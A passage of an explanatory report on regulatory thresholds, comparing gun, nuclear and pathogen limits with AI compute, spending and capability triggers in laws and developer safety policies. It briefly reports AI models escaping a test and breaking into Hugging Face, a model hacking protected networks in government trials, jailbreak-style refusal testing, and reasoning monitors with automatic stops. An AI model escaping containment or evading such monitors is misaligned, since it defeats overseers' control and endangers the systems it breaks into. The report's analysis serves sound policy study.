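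In 2016, Chapman and two colleagues studied the question again with data covering more years. Gun deaths had again fallen faster after 1996, but the decline in suicides and homicides without guns had sped up even more. They concluded that they could not determine whether the reforms had caused the change in gun deaths. The evidence for an effect is strongest for gun suicide, although a massacre prompted the law. The evidence also covers a whole package of bans, buybacks, licensing and registration, so it offers little guidance on where to set any one threshold, such as the ten-round limit for .22 rifles.

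### Removing highly enriched uranium

Nuclear officials measure progress in kilograms of material and numbers of reactors. NNSA (2026) reports that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries. NNSA counted a Kyoto University research facility, which the university converted from HEU to HALEU, as the 111th reactor worldwide that the programme had converted or verified as shut down.

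Neither number is a direct measure of safety. Some of the reactors that shut down were old and might have closed anyway, and removing a kilogram matters more in some places than in others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the transfer of nearly 700 kilograms of HEU from Britain to the United States as the largest of its kind up to that time. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the transfer did nothing to stop a new state from getting them, though it may have reduced the risk of theft. In 2026 NNSA removed 13.5 kilograms of uranium from Venezuela, at most about half of one IAEA significant quantity, but this was all the enriched uranium left at the country's old research reactor.

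The 20 per cent threshold helped by giving engineers a target for replacement fuels and letting governments agree on which material to remove without negotiating over every reactor. But replacing the fuel and removing the old material also took money and political effort. Research at the Venezuelan reactor ended in 1991, yet its fuel, which was above the threshold, stayed there for another 35 years, until the Trump administration made its removal a priority. The work continues, and in its 2026 budget request the Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress to fund further conversions and the dilution of HEU.

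### Products just below the limit

Much of the converted fuel is enriched to 19.75 per cent, which leaves a quarter of a percentage point below the 20 per cent limit for errors in manufacturing and measurement. For a reactor that used to run on weapons-grade uranium, this is successful compliance. Its fuel is much less enriched than before, so a thief or a government would need far more of it to make a weapon.

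Designers of new power reactors are raising enrichment from the level used in ordinary power stations to 19.75 per cent, just below the point where the rules for HEU apply. Their reactors have much larger cores and may increase the danger that conversion reduced, although both uses comply with the same limit. Regulators told the designers that anything below 20 per cent was acceptable, so they are not evading the rules.

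Rifle makers responded to the 1994 feature test by removing the banned features. Koper and colleagues list legal substitutes for several banned guns, including the Colt Sporter for the Colt AR-15. They note that the banned features had little to do with how the weapons operated, and that removing them was enough to make a gun legal. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, estimated that manufacturers had made more than a million assault weapons since the ban, with "only slight, cosmetic differences" from the prohibited ones. Opponents of the ban disagreed with the center about the law, but both sides thought the redesigned rifles were about as dangerous as the old ones.

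Closeness to a limit is therefore not in itself a sign of evasion. Several companies sell 249-gram drones, and a lighter drone does hit the ground with less energy. The relevant tests are that the product is actually less dangerous than the one it replaced, and that no factor the rule ignores has grown in the meantime. The drone and the converted reactor pass both tests. The redesigned rifle fails the first, and a reactor holding tonnes of HALEU may fail the second. Magazines are an intermediate case, since a gunman can carry several ten-round magazines but has to stop to change them.

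Laboratories also give up work that falls above the threshold. Berger and colleagues describe researchers who switched to unregulated work, and drug developers that closed their own select agent laboratories and hired specialist contractors. Using contractors may improve security, because fewer sites hold dangerous agents. Switching to unregulated work also reduces risk, but it leaves undone research that the government wanted.

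### Attacks that did not happen

No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, and the United States has had no deadly select-agent attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters since then. A simple calculation shows that this record is only weak evidence that the controls worked.

Suppose that a catastrophic attack would occur on average once in 50 years without controls and once in 100 years with them. If attacks happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). Over 20 years, that chance is 67 per cent without controls and 82 per cent with them. Twenty years without an attack is therefore likely either way, and is only weak evidence that the controls work. It would take about 300 years without an attack for the record to be 20 times as likely with controls as without them, and by then the technology and the threat would no longer resemble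 what the calculation assumed.

Mass shootings in Australia are also rare, but they were frequent enough before 1996 that their absence afterward is some evidence that the rate fell. At the earlier rate of 13 in 18 years, the chance of none in the next ten years would have been less than one in a thousand. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the absence, though something other than the 1996 reforms could have lowered the rate. New Zealand, which left many semi-automatic rifles legal, also went two decades without a mass shooting, until a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019.

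Regulators of rarer dangers rely on counting smaller events. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. Releases include workers' possible exposure inside a laboratory, and none of those reported that year made anyone ill. Background checks identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, most often because of their immigration status. An earlier analysis that Morse cites found no thefts from 2004 to 2010 and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that the lost shipment had been destroyed in transit.

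Such counts can overstate or understate the risk. Laboratories reported about 91 releases a year between 2004 and 2010, so the 2024 figure is three times as high, although fewer laboratories were registered. Safety may have worsened, but staff may also have become more willing to report small accidents. A record without thefts does not rule out misuse, because someone with authorised access may not need to steal anything that an inventory would show as missing. As Berger and colleagues recount, the FBI identified the sender of the 2001 letters as an army researcher of 30 years' standing.

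Exercises come closer to testing the controls themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on power stations and on fuel plants with Category I material to see whether the guards can stop them. A failed exercise reveals a weakness before a real attacker finds it. But the exercises only test sites above a threshold, so they cannot show whether the threshold left out a site that needed the same protection.

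## Computing power and company size as triggers for AI rules

The first legal thresholds for AI models date from October 2023, so it is too early to count what they have prevented. But there is already some evidence on the narrower question of how closely training compute, the main trigger, tracks what a model can do.

### Calculating training compute

Lawmakers chose training compute because of scaling laws, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2020. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error, called loss, falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, so officials could use compute as a measure that rose with ability. Developers also calculate it in advance because they have to reserve thousands of chips.

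A common rule of thumb is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only 38 per cent of the 10²⁶ used in American laws. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

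Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026) uses this method to check where its models stand under the EU act. The larger model came to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-twentieth of the threshold. That total was 2.2 times the estimate produced by assuming that every chip ran at 30 per cent of its top speed. The difference did not change this model's status, but a difference of that size could decide the status of a model close to the threshold.

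### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training; report security measures and safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
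| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same two thresholds as California | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |

These rules are closer to registration than to licensing, because developers may start training without permission. They require developers to disclose information and, in the EU, to manage risk.

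President Biden's order gave no reasons for either number. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the general threshold was designed to capture future models. Nobody had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, the threshold was nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

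The EU set its threshold low enough to cover the most advanced existing models. The act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. When negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that the capabilities of such models were not yet well enough understood.

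Both numbers were therefore set relative to the models of 2023, rather than from an estimate of harm such as the drone task force's calculation or Hafstad's cap on uranium. Proposals for international agreements show how little basis there is for choosing a particular number. Four proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

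### How the European rules work

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. The Commission can also amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but it was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing limits.

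Many companies build on models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most modifications use far less, so the legal duties stay with the original developer.

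The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers.

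The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, a gap that changing the threshold would not close. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be.

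### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses both compute and company size as triggers. Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model above the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models used inside the company. The law therefore covers some models that are never released to the public. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

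The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need updating, but officials cannot change the threshold themselves. In November 2026 the state announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed with legislators to revise the act because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's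 revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

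A revenue test is easy to check against a company's accounts, and it spares small firms the heavier duties. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors without selling anything would also escape them.

### How many models exceed the limits

No government publishes a count of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI had identified 33 by the middle of 2025 and could not rule out another 22. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If that pace continued, the total passed 60 before the end of 2026. The threshold now covers dozens of models, many of them well behind the leaders, although it was meant to single out the most advanced.

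Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶. The first that Epoch AI identified was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. These May 2025 forecasts assumed that companies would keep making their largest training runs bigger.

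Outsiders can rarely be sure whether a model's training compute is above or below a threshold. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of thirty. Regulators can ask developers for the figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical means of checking the answers.

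### The case for a first filter

The most careful case for compute thresholds, by Heim and Koessler, is a modest one. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but these correlations are imperfect, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide what precautions each one needs.

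They argue that no other measure works as well for that purpose. Developers know how much compute they will use before training begins, so a regulator can require protection against theft during training. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing a company bought without seeing the company's model. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts training compute to stay under it will normally get a less capable model. Rifle makers, by contrast, could remove a bayonet mount without weakening the rifle. And because compute is expensive, the threshold does not affect most small companies and universities. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a single training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

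They conclude from this that cruder proxies should generally trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A company that has to notify the government and test its model loses little if the model turns out to be harmless. The drone task force reasoned similarly when it agreed to a 250-gram threshold only for registration.

Heim and Koessler are less certain how to keep a threshold up to date. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also let more small developers reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator wants to keep its workload manageable. Officials faced a similar conflict with the computer export controls, between what they wanted to control and what they could control in practice.

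### The veto of SB 1047

California had first tried to impose heavier duties at the same compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test during debate because critics expected the compute limit to cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million, and be able to shut a model down completely.

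Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions.

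Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year and expanded it on the advice of the governor's expert group, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. The new law kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so the objection to the trigger in Newsom's veto message still applied, but it mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing. This fits Heim and Koessler's rule better than it fits the veto message.

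### Capability without the compute

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that fixed limits were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023. By the rule of thumb, the smaller model had used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker recommended limits that adjust to the models being released, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked how limited a role compute plays in the actual rules, where it mainly triggers reporting and testing.

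Improvements in algorithms are the most predictable source of error. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the American limits.

Distillation can lower the requirement much faster. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities without most of the cost. New York's original act expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. California's law has no such clause, and New York has since moved its definitions closer to California's. The EU act partly addresses the problem by counting the compute that a developer uses to generate training data.

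A third route, spending more compute each time someone uses a model, became prominent in the month of Newsom's veto. OpenAI's o1 worked through problems at length before answering, and it performed better the longer it ran. Its small version, o1-mini, showed that this can make up for less training compute. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. *Beyond Training* points out that the American and European thresholds count nothing that happens after training. As an illustration, it suggests a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations in a conventional design might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts.

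Heim and Koessler had written a few months earlier that any weakening of the link between compute and capability would probably be gradual. They had also recommended counting only the first and largest stage of training, because later stages typically added about 1 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that outside estimates for those later stages had risen to between 10 and 20 per cent by July 2025. California and the EU count the later stages too, which now looks like the better choice.

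The American order set a compute limit for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, because models that work with proteins or DNA typically need much less compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower limit made sense, because data quality matters more in biology, there is less evidence of scaling laws there, and a low limit might cover many academic groups. The order has since been revoked, and no law in the table has a separate threshold for biological models. The European and state laws apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model can fall outside them however much compute went into it.

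How to count the computing power used in training is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should include failed training runs that they restart from an earlier point, or experiments that didn't improve the model. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, so their training would have no clear end. Each question has several reasonable answers, and different states could choose different ones.

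### Whether compute still predicts capability

Until about 2024, training compute and test scores were correlated closely enough that Epoch AI could estimate a model's compute from its scores when the developer had not disclosed it. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not use the method for models such as o1, because the extra computing they do during use may have changed the relationship between training compute and scores.

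Evidence since then suggests that training compute is a poor measure of how leading models differ in capability. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

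In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Some of these models had pushed the frontier of what AI could do. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

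This is the strongest evidence so far against 10²⁶ as a boundary. The threshold was supposed to lie above every model of 2023 and catch the more capable ones that followed. Three years later, some frontier models fall below it. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ is still a frontier developer under California law, but it must publish reports only for its models above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most leading models, but it also covers many weaker ones.

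Compute still matters. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁶ by similar methods, so a low threshold can exclude most of the thousands of smaller models. Such a threshold serves as the first filter that Heim and Koessler wanted, but it is much less useful for picking out the few most dangerous models.

Developers have begun to discuss loss as a replacement for compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures only the first stage of training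 and so misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other skills. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of the progress that has also weakened the compute thresholds.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI models instead of trying to identify dangerous models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties would apply to all its work, regardless of how much compute each model used. The United States already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can make the rest unsafe.

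The approach avoids having to define training compute or decide when a modified model is a new one. It also covers dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a spy stealing the method for training a powerful system or an employee sabotaging the company's safety controls. It would cover the Claude models below 10²⁶, since the trigger is Anthropic's budget. Planned spending is known before training starts, which is also one of the main advantages of using compute as a trigger.

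One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but recent figures give some reason for doubt. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the later rate, it would spend $1 billion in less than ten days. Part of that money pays for serving customers, which the sample clause would not count, but spending at the frontier has been growing about as fast as training compute. A fixed limit of $1 billion could soon cover companies far behind the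 leaders. The defence is that the leading companies change slowly, so legislators could raise the limit without much risk of excluding the companies they most want to cover.

The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may not stay with rich companies. If algorithms keep improving, a developer with a small budget could eventually build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and neither a spending threshold nor a high compute threshold would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They write that strict controls on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, but that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, and argue that the largest developers would need special oversight even then.

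## Tested capabilities as triggers for AI rules

A rule based on what a model can do would cover a dangerous model even if its developer had spent little on it. Such rules exist mainly in AI companies' own safety policies. California's SB 53 gives large developers' policies some legal force, but each company still decides which abilities count as dangerous and how to test for them.

### From a harm to a safeguard

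OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company builds a capability threshold:

1. Name the harm. OpenAI plans for "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Describe the ability that would make it likely, such as helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat.
3. Choose tests that track the ability. These range from automatic question sets to trials in which experts work with the model.
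4. Decide what result counts. The thresholds are descriptions in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores fits them.
5. Attach safeguards. An internal group recommends them, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice.

OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if it is plausible, measurable and severe. The danger must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its damage must be immediate or irreversible. Help with nuclear weapons is on a separate list for further research.

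### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare compute, capability and risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter, and they would make tested capabilities the main trigger for safeguards. Other industries already use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

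Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal trigger in theory, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds.

Suppose a government is worried about a type of cyberattack that would cause $10 billion in damage. It decides that an AI model may raise the yearly probability of such an attack by at most 0.5 percentage points, or $50 million in expected damage a year. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps from using the AI to the damage. If they expect 25 groups to attempt the attack, the AI may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.02 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 25). The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the AI's help would exceed that limit. If safeguards kept nine in ten groups from getting any help, the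 limit for each remaining group would be ten times higher.

The drone task force similarly converted a risk of death into a weight, but it could use research on falling debris. Nobody has comparable data on how many groups would use an AI model for a major attack. If there were 250 groups instead of 25, the limit in the example would be ten times lower. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences.

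A risk threshold also commits a company to an acceptable level of danger before it has a finished product to sell. But the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates. Partly for that reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than settle them, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

### Biological and cyber thresholds

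The three leading American developers word their thresholds differently. The table paraphrases examples from OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
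| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

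Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, since expected harm is probability multiplied by severity.

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 keeps the threshold fixed. If testers compared each new model with the best one already available, a series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's other biological threshold, for new kinds of weapon, also uses an old baseline. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team with only 2023 AI would have had to recruit.

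In Kaplow's terms, these thresholds are standards, since words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls OpenAI's lower cyber threshold "pretty vague". It also raises the concern that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it can automate their work, the capability the threshold describes.

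Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It said it stopped because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Those are good reasons for a company to keep its own policy flexible. The same flexibility would cause more difficulty in legislation, because developers could not be sure in advance whether the law covered them. Similar uncertainty helped defeat ATF's rule on pistol braces.

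### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the next tier, in Astra, a model it was still developing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how much further the ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training. So it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials it also broke into a well-protected browser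 and operating system through previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The framework told OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after its announcement, having decided that the new safeguards were sufficient. They included:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably
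- limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first
- monitoring its reasoning and actions, with automatic stops for unauthorised activity.

In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on the other layers to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

It is hard to tell how much delay the threshold caused. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it attributes the clearest stop, a two-week pause in some training, to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore applying the threshold, designing and judging the safeguards, and revising the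 rules in the same few weeks.

Outside evidence came in December from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates "Critical", broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April the best model had only just managed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

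According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. They are still good evidence for OpenAI's rating, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model is able to do, and safeguards may block an ability without removing it.

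### Anthropic and the doubling of progress

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research, since faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, provided automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

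Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Gains compound, so two years of progress would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, taking no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a broad index of capabilities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR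 tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

The threshold of 2 falls well inside these ranges, so measurements alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. If its policy had not included the word "expect", Anthropic could have waited before declaring that it had met the threshold.

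Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious research on security, detailed records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks for dangerous goals in its models. An outside expert must also review any risk report on such models if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

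This is weaker than Anthropic's policy before February 2026, which committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Neither crossing worked like a licence refusal, because OpenAI added safeguards and released its model, while Anthropic took on security, record-keeping and disclosure duties.

### What a low score can prove

It is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model succeeds in all twelve runs of a test, there is little doubt that it has the ability. But if it fails all twelve, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty with more runs, though complex tests take hours and cost money.

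Results also depend on the tools that testers give the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which only one of the 18 models broke into a live network. A cheap harness, software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, then closed the gap between the models. A developer that tests without a harness could therefore place a model in the wrong tier. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, although it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

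The usual reply is to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning well before further scaling could push a model past a threshold. The company dropped the figure because it could not confidently predict how much a given increase in scale would raise a model's capabilities. Makers of reactor fuel need a margin of only a quarter of a percentage point, but the margin for AI would have to be much wider. If Anthropic had acted as soon as the upper end of an interval like METR's reached 2, it would have acted at a measured rate of about 1.4. A cautious threshold could therefore impose duties on a developer whose progress had sped up by much less than the policy was meant to cover.

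OpenAI left a different kind of margin when it acted on 7 August because it could not rule out the ability. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer and requires no exact buffer, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act. Anthropic found by early 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold had become harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

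### Models that recognise a test

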